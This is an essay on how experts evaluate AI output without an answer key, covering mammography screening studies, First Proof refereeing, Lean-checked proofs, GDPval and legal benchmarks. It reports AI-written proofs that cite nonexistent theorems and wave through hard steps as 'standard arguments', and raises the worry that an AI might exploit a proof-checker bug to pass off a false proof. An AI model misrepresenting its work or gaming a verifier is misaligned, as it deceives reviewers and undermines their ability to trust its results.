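However, those women were a small part of the system's apparent false alarms. It flagged roughly 6,700 women in whom doctors had found no cancer at the time, and only about 4% of them were diagnosed within 39 months. A doctor who sees nothing on a scan and dismisses the alarm will therefore usually be right. Some of the successful alarms were also partly luck. When the system flagged a woman with a future interval cancer, it marked the right breast 88% of the time but the exact spot only 58% of the time.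 *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports a similar result for another system, which marked the right place for 16 of 46 interval cancers and the wrong place for 11. A score based only on whether the system raised an alarm would count all 27 as successes.

Catching a cancer early may only require noticing a faint sign that a doctor overlooked but could see on a second look. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists examined mammograms of 119 Swiss women who were later diagnosed with interval cancers. The researchers had mixed these with 90 normal mammograms, so the radiologists did not know which were which. The radiologists agreed that 37 of the 119 showed something suspicious and that the other 82 did not.

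An AI system gave a score of 50 or more out of 100 to 51% of the 37 suspicious mammograms. It scored 13.4% of the other 82 that high, exactly the rate in a comparison group of women without cancer. Subelack and colleagues take the high scores among the 82 as a sign that AI can detect some cancers where radiologists see nothing, but given the identical rate in women without cancer, those scores could easily be coincidence. The numbers are small and the comparison group came from the manufacturer's own data, so AI may still have a modest ability to detect such cancers. For now, most of the cancers AI catches early seem to be ones that doctors could have seen, so a grader with more time might well give the system credit for them.

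### When doctors overrule a correct alarm

Screening programmes send disputed mammograms to arbitration, where other readers make the final decision. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used this stage to test whether doctors accept early detections by Google's AI system. They replaced the second human reader with the system for 45,602 women from two UK screening centres. Twenty-two readers then arbitrated in pairs. They could see the system's marks but did not know what had happened to the women.

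| Share of later cancers caught | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers, before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Interval cancers, after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers, before arbitration | 12.8% | 34.0% |
| Next-round cancers, after arbitration | 5.5% | 8.1% |

The system more than doubled the number of later cancers flagged, but the arbitrators' decisions reversed nearly all of that gain. Altogether they overruled 93 correct alarms. They said they were dissatisfied with the system's assessment in 87% of those cases, compared with 48% of all the arbitrated cases that involved the system. Some of that difference is to be expected, because people who have just overruled an alarm are bound to be less satisfied with it. Still, a developer who had scored the system by these doctors' satisfaction would have marked it down for correctly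 flagging cancers.

The arbitrators had good reasons to be sceptical. Experts had recorded the true position of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of these the system had marked the wrong place, so a doctor who found healthy tissue there was right about that spot. Arbitration also spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall. Across the whole study, one human reader with AI was at least as accurate as two human readers, and people had far fewer mammograms to read.

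Earlier mammograms may have contributed to the mistakes. They were available for 75% of the overruled cancers but only about half of all arbitrated cases, and readers often said the older images had changed their decision. Comparing scans over time is the kind of know-how that Lebovitz and colleagues consider essential, and it normally helps doctors dismiss harmless features that have not changed. It may be less reliable when a cancer is at such an early stage that it has hardly changed either. Warren and colleagues suggest that a system that explained its alarms better could lead to earlier detection, but they did not test one in their study.

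### Comparing groups of patients

A randomised trial can measure whether AI helps without anyone deciding whether each alarm was justified. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. The trial randomly allocated women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, the software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

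| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer wrongly recalled | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The detection rates are from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The trial met its goal of showing that AI support did not make interval cancers much more common.

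The trial measured radiologists working with AI, so it doesn't show how the software would do alone. If the software had marked a cancer and the radiologist had dismissed it, the woman would have counted as a missed case, just as if the software had marked nothing. This is probably the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, but it is less helpful for finding out whether the software has become better than the radiologists.

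### What outcomes cannot settle

The Swedish results also show that outcomes can be hard to interpret. Based on the rates in the table, the AI group had about 75 more cancers detected at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within about two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have harmed the woman, and detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis.

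Overdiagnosis inflates the share of cancers caught. If all 75 extra cancers had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had not fallen, the share caught at screening would still have risen from about 74% to 78%, with no benefit to anyone. *Lost in digitization* explains that a further test cannot expose such a case because the abnormality meets the pathologist's definition of disease, so the diagnosis counts as correct even if the disease would never have harmed the patient. According to the European Cancer Prevention Organization's paper, most of the extra cancers in Sweden were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the paper interprets as a sign of real benefit. Comparing the two groups at later screenings would be a stronger test, because if AI had only found cancers earlier, those cancers should then be missing from the AI group.

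Treatment interferes more directly with checking a prediction, because it can change the outcome. Suppose an AI system predicts that a patient will have a heart attack within a year, the doctor prescribes a drug, and no heart attack follows. Either the prediction was wrong or the drug worked, and the patient's record can't show which. Likewise, once a surgeon removes a tumour, no one can learn what it would have done. Trials get around this by comparing whole groups, but they can't show whether a particular prediction was right.

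Lebovitz and colleagues point out that a patient who never comes back may have recovered because the diagnosis was right, recovered although it was wrong, or got worse and gone to another doctor. Kelly and colleagues needed a later scan to confirm that a woman had been healthy, so they left out women who had neither a later scan nor a diagnosis of cancer. They acknowledge that this may have removed women whose circumstances made it hard to attend regularly. A system could do badly for those women without the researchers finding out.

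Outcomes also take years to collect. Kelly and colleagues could follow women for 39 months because the mammograms dated mostly from 2015 and 2016. When they ran the system at two screening services in late 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care, it initially flagged 11 to 12% of women, while the first human readers flagged 4 to 5%, so the researchers had to make it less sensitive. New scanners and changes in how doctors read mammograms were part of the reason. By the time three years of outcomes are available, the system or the hospital may have changed too much for the results to apply.

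Even an outcome such as "cancer" usually depends on a pathologist's opinion of a biopsy. This matters little for invasive cancer, where 96% of diagnoses in Elmore and colleagues' study matched the panel's. It matters more for DCIS, and counting atypia as an outcome would reintroduce most of the disagreement that using outcomes was meant to avoid.

### Written diagnoses and advice

Language models that suggest diagnoses or advise patients are harder to check against outcomes than software that reads scans. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, separates image reading from open-ended work. For image reading, it finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, both of which have had randomised trials. In open-ended work, a doctor has to turn unstructured information into possible diagnoses and a treatment plan. Tests of language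 models on such work often rely on physicians' grades, like the 9,217 scores from 11 physicians mentioned at the start.

There is little reason to expect these graders to agree more than the pathologists did. The pathologists in Elmore and colleagues' study assigned each slide to one of four categories. A physician who grades a page of advice has to weigh its accuracy, caution and omissions, and two competent physicians may weigh these differently.

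Diagnosis is easier to test than treatment advice. Researchers can take old cases in which a biopsy or an operation later established what was wrong, and give the model only the information that doctors had at the beginning. The graders then only have to decide whether the right disease appears in the model's list, which they can do even if they would never have thought of it themselves. Records can't provide an answer key for treatment advice in the same way, because they show only what happened under the treatment the patient had. If a model recommends a treatment that the graders would not have chosen, the reliable way to find out which is better is to randomise patients between that treatment and the graders' choice.

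## Can mathematicians grade proofs they could not have found?

A project called First Proof tested AI systems on research mathematics twice in the first half of 2026, and its organisers found the proofs much harder to grade than they should be in principle. A proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs to confirm it, even a reader who could never have found it. It should therefore be far easier to grade than a diagnosis, which doctors may have to wait years to check, and mathematics should be the field where experts are most able to judge work beyond their own ability.

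### From an open challenge to blind refereeing

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof*. They had proved each one in roughly five pages or less, but had kept the proofs off the internet so that no AI system could look them up. Anyone could try the questions for about a week. The organisers set no formal marking scheme. A correct proof did not have to resemble theirs, so only a human expert could grade it.

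Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that AI systems solved at least six of the ten problems. But the organisers found some solutions almost impossible to vet, and they could not always tell how much a mathematician had helped.

For the second batch, in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *First Proof Second Batch*) ran the systems themselves and copied the way journals referee papers. They collected ten new unpublished problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university "harnesses", programs that call public AI models many times and have them check the work. The four systems produced 39 solutions.

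Thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days to grade the AI systems' solutions. Two or three specialists read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it, and the editors then settled on one verdict. A verdict of essentially flawless or minor revisions counted as a pass. Referees treated an error as minor if they would trust a competent colleague to fix it without checking the fix.

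| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH Zurich and Aarhus | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

At least one system passed on each of seven of the ten problems. A technical fault left the Zurich system with only nine verdicts. AI has advanced so quickly since June that these scores are a poor guide to what it can prove now, but the referees' experience is still informative.

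### What the referees struggled with

Thirty experts graded the solutions over two days, spending about one and a half person-days on each solution of at most 12 pages. That is fast for the field. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that refereeing a typical proof takes half a year or more, though much of that is presumably waiting.

Checking a proof was still easier than finding one, at least for people. The two mathematicians who supplied Problem 6, on lattices, had spent four or five months on it. In two days, three referees confirmed that two of the AI proofs were complete and found where a third broke down. The AI systems, however, wrote proofs faster than people could check them, with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro writing nine of its ten solutions in under six hours. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, according to Xena's *…and the proof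 is checked in Lean* (2026). If referees worked at the same rate as First Proof's, checking these papers would take about 1,100 days of expert time, even if none were longer or harder than the First Proof solutions. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error.

The editors' summaries describe disagreements about how serious a fault was, but no case in which one referee passed a solution and another failed it. The referees argued longest over a solution to Problem 8, on matroids, which relied on a claim it presented as a known fact. It cited two works for the claim, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, but concluded that proving it would take substantial work. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and the editors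 rejected it. A referee also flagged an unclear step in a solution to Problem 2, but that step turned out to follow immediately from a textbook formula.

A step missing from a proof can be a trivial omission or the whole difficulty of the problem, and a referee may have to do some mathematics to find out which. Referees can check a proof that is written out in full without being able to find it themselves, but checking one with a gap takes some of the skill that the author should have shown.

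The solutions had many such gaps. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems tended to treat routine parts in great detail and gloss over the hardest steps, sometimes by citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the result. One solution to Problem 4 quoted a theorem nearly identical to the one it was supposed to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. A solution to Problem 5 misquoted a result that holds "almost everywhere" as holding everywhere, which concealed the central difficulty. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble finding that error.

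People who write out the easy steps of a proof with great care have usually been careful with the hard ones too. A referee who assumed the same of these solutions would have trusted them too much. The First Proof referees seem not to have made this mistake, probably because they were specialists who knew where the difficulty lay. They also judged correctness separately from style, as the organisers had asked. One referee called a solution to Problem 7 the "least like a mathematician", but it still passed because the argument was correct.

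The referees' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they could ask each other for clarification and their reports omit any error that all of them overlooked. People had also solved every problem beforehand. Two of the rejected solutions tried to prove the opposite of the right answer, which is easy to notice when that answer is already known. The Zurich system's solution to Problem 5 was the closest the referees came to judging work that nobody had anticipated. It took a different route from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. This is only one case, but it suggests that specialists can recognise an unfamiliar argument as correct when it is written out in full.

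### Proofs that a program checks

An author using a proof assistant must write out the whole argument. Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. To show in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author writes the numbers as 2a and 2b, rewrites their sum as 2(a + b), and justifies that step with a rule already in Lean. Lean rejects the proof if the justification is missing.

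Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that a small program called the kernel has to check every proof in Lean. The AI system that wrote the proof can be complicated or unreliable, because only the kernel has to be right. The kernel does not accept an appeal to "standard arguments". An author can use an earlier theorem only if it has also been proved in Lean or if the author openly assumes it as an axiom, and a single command lists the axioms behind any result. These requirements would have immediately exposed the invented theorem in Problem 4 and the unproved "fact" in Problem 8.

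The kernel can also make mistakes. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people discovered several in Lean's kernel and similar programs. Some worried that an AI system might exploit a bug to pass off a false proof. Breitner had not seen one try this without being asked, but Lean's developers still strengthened their defences. They encourage people to run proofs through several checkers written by different programmers, on the theory that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. The checkers' errors are therefore mostly unrelated, which is rarely true of human experts with similar training. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

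On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it, with no pauses to think.

A joint statement the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. The communities had confirmed four things:

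- the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, was the right one, which experts in number theory had vetted;
- the code compiled without errors, as dozens of people reported;
- the theorem that the code proved was exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools;
- the proof was valid, according to Lean's own kernel and several other checkers in different programming languages.

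*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records many of these checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker went through the whole proof in less than 28 minutes, whereas the First Proof referees had taken two days to review 39 short proofs.

The people who certified the proof could not have found it, had not read it, and did not need to understand it. Their verdict is still more reliable than a referee's on a ten-page paper. Only the first of the four checks used human expertise, and it covered a statement short enough for number theorists to read.

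### Whether the theorem is the right one

A program can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. The Xena post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that a reader could easily mistake for the real one: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement because it is well formed.

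This slip would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false version. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds but establishes less than everyone thinks. About 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code had an obvious form of this problem, because the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

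An expert can usually tell quickly whether a formal statement matches the intended one, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Lean's version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines that Mathlib lacks. Stating the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups, takes about 5,600 lines, which an AI system wrote. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those definitions carefully, and considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that they are right.

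That is good evidence that the definitions left no group off the list, since omitting one would make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But if a definition were too broad and let in extra groups, the theorem would still be true, only weaker than it should be, and people would have to read the definitions to find that out. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are generally optimistic about AI, but warn that a rush to put all of mathematics into Lean could do lasting damage.

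Five physicists and mathematicians faced this task after OpenAI gave them a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a statement of 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid. The hard question was whether the theorem proved was the one OpenAI had announced.

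At first, the formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. An existence proof can fall short in this way when its list of requirements is incomplete. Suppose someone claims to have constructed the sine function, but the formal theorem proves only that some smooth function equals zero at zero and never exceeds one. The function that is zero everywhere also meets those conditions. The committee therefore wrote its own, stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

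The Riemann proof took a day to certify, while the committee needed weeks. According to the committee's statement of 3 November, Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The difference is partly because the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, so experts had agreed on its formal statement before anyone had a proof to defend.

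The Yang–Mills case is encouraging about expert judgement because it shows that experts can find a real shortcoming in work they had neither produced nor expected. The experts had to say what a Yang–Mills theory must satisfy, which they knew from their own field, while a program did the part that might have been beyond them. This division of labour works as long as people know what the theorem ought to say. It would work much less well if an AI system proved something about objects it had invented, because nobody would have a standard definition to compare them with.

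### Credit and importance

A Lean proof also doesn't show where an idea came from. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction is based on. The First Proof referees made the same complaint about solutions to Problem 2. Three systems solved it by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two of them reused even the paper's labels without citing it, and the third cited it only as background for another part of the proof. All three passed because the organisers had told the referees not to fail correct mathematics for poor citations.

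Referees need to know the literature to notice that a proof borrows from earlier work, but they don't need to be able to come up with the proof themselves. This is probably one of the tasks for which a judge's own ability matters least. But referees can recognise borrowings only from work they know, and an AI system may have read far more than they have.

Mathematicians disagree much more about whether the results matter. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and that OpenAI had ignored the norms of research. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) finds that complaint absurd. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them in many ways, some of them practical.

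Both positions make human understanding important, but a certificate from Lean does not provide it. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof, they were still looking forward to the work that would explain its ideas. A judge can't use a program that only checks steps to decide whether a proof contains a fruitful idea. The First Proof organisers also left this unmeasured, choosing to test only whether AI systems could answer questions that mathematicians had already selected. They had no concrete proposal for testing whether a system can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

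### The "post-comprehension" argument

Marro and colleagues argued in February that AI testing may be heading for a "post-comprehension regime", in which people can no longer set hard enough questions and check the answers. Their main evidence was that models had quickly mastered one mathematics test after another, from school arithmetic to competition problems, and were improving quickly on research-level questions.

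In mathematics, machine checking removes much of this worry. It can establish that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct without a reference answer, or that a 17-million-line proof is correct without anyone grasping it as a whole. Examiners can also set questions they can't solve themselves, such as open conjectures, as *FrontierMath Erdős* does.

Open conjectures are awkward test questions, though. If every system fails on one, the examiner can't tell whether it is very hard, false, or impossible to prove or disprove from the usual axioms. A conjecture also stops being a good test once someone publishes a proof. Lean rules out vague questions, but the faulty version of Fermat's theorem was precise too. Marro and colleagues similarly write that formal tools help, but people still have to understand how the tools behave and make sure that the inputs are well specified.

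One proposal is for people to judge only specific alleged errors instead of whole answers. First Proof offers good examples of errors that can be judged this way. One solution to Problem 4 relied on two inequalities between sizes of four-dimensional boxes. A referee noticed that doubling every length multiplied one side by 16 and the other by 32, so the inequalities could not hold at every scale. Confirming this takes no special insight into the problem.

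Marro and colleagues had eight AI models write 352 mathematics questions and answer each other's. The model that had written a question could accept another model's answer or point to an error in it. The remaining models voted on the alleged error, and people with degrees in mathematics or computer science decided the cases where the vote was not unanimous. The resulting ranking of the models correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with their results in three mathematics competitions.

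GPT-3.5, the weakest of the eight models at answering questions, agreed with the human decisions on alleged errors 93% of the time. GPT-5.2, one of the strongest, agreed 90% of the time. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that a weak judge can reliably assess narrow claims about a much stronger performer's work. The result is promising, but the evidence is limited. The reported percentages all fit a sample of 61 cases, which would make the gap between the two models two cases. The human decisions are also not an independent check, and the people who made them could use AI models for help.

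A more serious weakness is that the method counts an answer as correct if nobody has raised an error that the judges uphold. If the model that wrote the question would make the same mistake as the model that answered it, neither will flag it. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so this could become more common as models improve. Lean does not have this problem, because it accepts a proof only when every step is present and valid.

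Narrow claims can also be hard to judge. In Problem 8 the referees knew exactly which step was in doubt and still could not settle it. Under the rules of Marro and colleagues, a missing key step counts against the answer, so the judge does not have to fill the gap. This makes sense for weak judges, but it will sometimes fail a correct proof that omits a step its author thought obvious. The answering model can defend its answer before the ruling, which would help with an unclear step like the one in Problem 2, where it could have quoted the textbook formula.

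Marro and colleagues think their approach can work for questions that nobody can state in a formal language, provided that wrong answers contain errors people can point to. They tested it only in mathematics. A lawyer may be able to show that a memo cites a case that does not exist, but a memo with no such error can still be bad advice, and Lean cannot check for that because nobody has formally defined good advice.

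## How is AI work judged when there is no answer key?

There is no formal definition of good legal advice, a good sales report or a good research paper. People who test AI systems on such work mostly ask someone in the profession to judge it. In a few recent studies, researchers also tried the work out or measured its results, which reveals some faults that professionals miss when they only read it.

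### How GDPval works

OpenAI's GDPval uses expert opinion on a large scale. Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 well-paid, mainly computer-based occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the work the professional produced in response.

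Human graders covered 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders from the task's occupation compared each attempt with the professional's work, which gave 1,980 comparisons per model.

The work was unlabelled, but the comparisons were not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who recognised AI work could have marked it up or down for that reason.

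Claude Opus 4.1, the top scorer, did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 was the most accurate but scored about 39%, against Claude's 47.6%. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files thoroughly, mostly for formatting faults, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Appearance is part of a slide deck's quality, so it was reasonable for the graders to reward it. But it is also the easiest thing to assess for someone who spends an hour or two on work that took a professional seven hours.

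### What 71% agreement means

GDPval counts two graders as agreeing fully if they give the same verdict, and as half agreeing if one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. On this measure, agreement is 71% between human graders and 66% between the automated grader and human graders. A grader who tossed a coin would score 50%. The automated grader is therefore 16 points above chance, about three-quarters of the human graders' 21-point margin.

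Both figures were highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that graders could more easily tell these models' work from a professional's and seldom preferred it. GPT-4o, for example, won only about one comparison in eight. A grader who always chose the professional's work, without reading anything, would have agreed with the experts on GPT-4o well over 80% of the time. Agreement therefore tends to fall as a model approaches the human level, even if the graders are as careful as before. It would probably rise again if a model won nearly every time, which would not mean that the graders had improved. (The automated grader, itself based on GPT-5, agreed least with people about OpenAI's own strongest models, one of the limits of LLM judges discussed earlier.)

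The researchers also asked other professionals to re-rate the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of their ratings, these professionals said GPT-5's work was better than the human version. In about 29%, they rated it as bad, including 3% where it would have been catastrophic in real use. In most of the rest, they rated it as acceptable but weaker than the human version. Nobody re-rated the comparisons that GPT-5 had won, though other professionals would presumably have reversed some of those too.

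### What a win rate shows once the AI usually wins

GDPval's published scores date from autumn 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced all seven it tested. As models improve, graders' mistakes affect the win rate more. If there are no ties, each grader picks the better piece of work 82% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, then two graders agree about 71% of the time, as GDPval's graders did.

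| Share of tasks on which the AI's work is truly better | Measured win rate | Share of measured losses that are graders' mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44% | 13% |
| 80% | 69% | 47% |
| 95% | 79% | 81% |
| 100% | 82% | 100% |

A model that is better on every task would score only 82%, three points more than a model that is worse on one task in 20. Real graders are surely more accurate when one piece of work is far better, so an outstanding model could score higher than this. But if the graders share mistakes, they may be less accurate than their agreement implies. Either way, as models improve, developers who study their losses to find weaknesses will increasingly be studying the graders' mistakes.

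A win rate also doesn't show how much better or worse the work is. Suppose one system prepares 100 tax returns slightly better than an accountant does. Another prepares 97 of them much better but omits the client's main source of income from the other three. The systems score 100% and 97%, though many clients would consider the second unusable. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of how much time and money AI could save don't include the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

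Once a model beats the professionals almost every time, developers can compare it with another strong model instead, but this comparison no longer measures either model against a person.

Winning comparisons also does not show that a system could do the job. Graders rated 89% of GDPval's tasks as well specified, but employees often have to work out what is wanted. GPT-5 did worse when the instructions were cut to 42% of their original length, because it struggled to infer the missing context.

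The research organisation Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) graded the results with a rubric based on the standards they expect of people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that their successors had not met the standard for an employee either. Epoch's scores are not comparable with GDPval's win rates, because work can beat a competitor's and still fall short of what an employer needs.

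### Rubrics against pairwise comparison in law

GDPval used pairwise comparisons and Epoch AI used a rubric, and developers rarely justify the choice. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 30 tasks typical of large US law firms, such as revising an indemnification clause or drafting questions for a client interview. The 51 lawyers who took part had a median of ten years' experience. Each alternated between using a rubric on one task and pairwise comparisons on the next, so nobody used both methods on the same task.

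The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work, so that they had an intended ranking to compare the lawyers' judgements with. The instructions varied qualities such as depth, precision and willingness to take a position. A method did well if the lawyers' judgements put the three levels in that order.

| Result | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
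| Single judgements that favoured the higher level (chance is 50%) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, pooling all lawyers on a task | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

For the rubric, the first row compares a lawyer's scores for two pieces of work and counts ties as half right. A single comparison was right only two times in three, but pooling the comparisons of about 17 lawyers per task recovered the intended order almost perfectly. Pooling helped the rubric scores much less because they contained little information about that order.

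The rubrics seem to have failed mainly because they measured the wrong things. When Yang and colleagues compared the points different levels earned on each criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. An expert can easily write a criterion such as "mentions the filing deadline", but a mediocre memo may satisfy it as well as an excellent one. Good judgement is much harder to specify in advance. Comparisons are also easier to make than grades, as noted earlier. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), LLM judges similarly disagreed far less about which answer was better than about what score it deserved.

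However, the better work was almost always longer, so a judge who always picked the longer document would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons in which the "excellent" document was unchanged but the weaker one had been replaced with a new, longer version that exceeded the excellent one in length. The lawyers preferred the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

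A simple model separates the two influences. Suppose that being longer adds L points to the excellent document's win rate, being shorter subtracts L, and its other merits add Q:

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Then L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0, so the lawyers would have preferred the excellent document about 57% of the time if both documents had been the same length. That is a little above the 54.2% for rubrics, but the two figures come from different pairs, and length may have affected the rubric scores too.

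Yang and colleagues caution that longer legal work may be better because it can cover more exceptions and risks. But lawyers who preferred a document labelled "excellent" only when it was longer can't have been responding mainly to depth or precision. Their speed may help explain this, since they took a median of under two minutes per comparison. That is very little time to compare two legal documents, even for a lawyer who sees the same three documents in different pairs. GDPval's graders took over an hour per comparison, so they may have relied less on length.

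JudgmentBench therefore shows that comparisons are quicker and recover the researchers' intended order more reliably. It does not show that lawyers who make comparisons are good judges of legal quality. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, adds that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers. All the qualities also rose and fell together, whereas real answers often differ in which legal issues they cover, which rubrics record well. On US law exams, according to the review, a judge comparing answers with the rubric in hand did as well as one using it to assign grades.

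Rubrics can also hide a fatal flaw. *SoK* describes a Polish exam for people who want to decide appeals about public contracts. The examining committee failed three AI-written rulings for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. An LLM judge gave the same rulings 85 to 90 points, even though it had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. One likely reason is that a ruling can be competent on most criteria and still reach a conclusion that makes it worthless.

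Rubrics and comparisons would probably fail differently for an AI system that is better than the experts. A rubric covers only what its writers thought of, so an argument that none of them would have found earns no extra points. A judge making a comparison can reward that argument, but can also reward an impressive document without understanding it. The rubric at least records which criteria earned points, so another expert can check them.

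### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

A research proposal is hard to judge because its value depends on experiments nobody has done yet. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared experts' ratings of ideas before and after other researchers carried them out. The ideas were new ways of prompting language models. Human experts proposed 19 of them, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, proposed 24.

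Si and colleagues randomly assigned each idea to one of 43 researchers, within the topics the researcher had chosen. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could adjust the details of the experiments but not the method. Reviewers then rated the papers without knowing whether a person or an AI system had come up with the idea.

| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
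|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Experts had rated the AI ideas higher on every measure, but that lead disappeared once there were results. The human ideas then had a small lead, which could easily be due to chance with only 43 ideas. The AI ideas' ratings fell more than the human ideas' ratings did, and that difference is much less likely to be due to chance.

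The reviewers' comments help to explain the fall. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work, saying, for example, that the paper would be exciting if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished papers could see that some methods hardly improved on a basic prompt. They also objected to weak comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable measures of success and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had mostly overlooked. Some of these problems must have been visible in the proposals already, so reviewers seem to have looked harder once there were results to explain.

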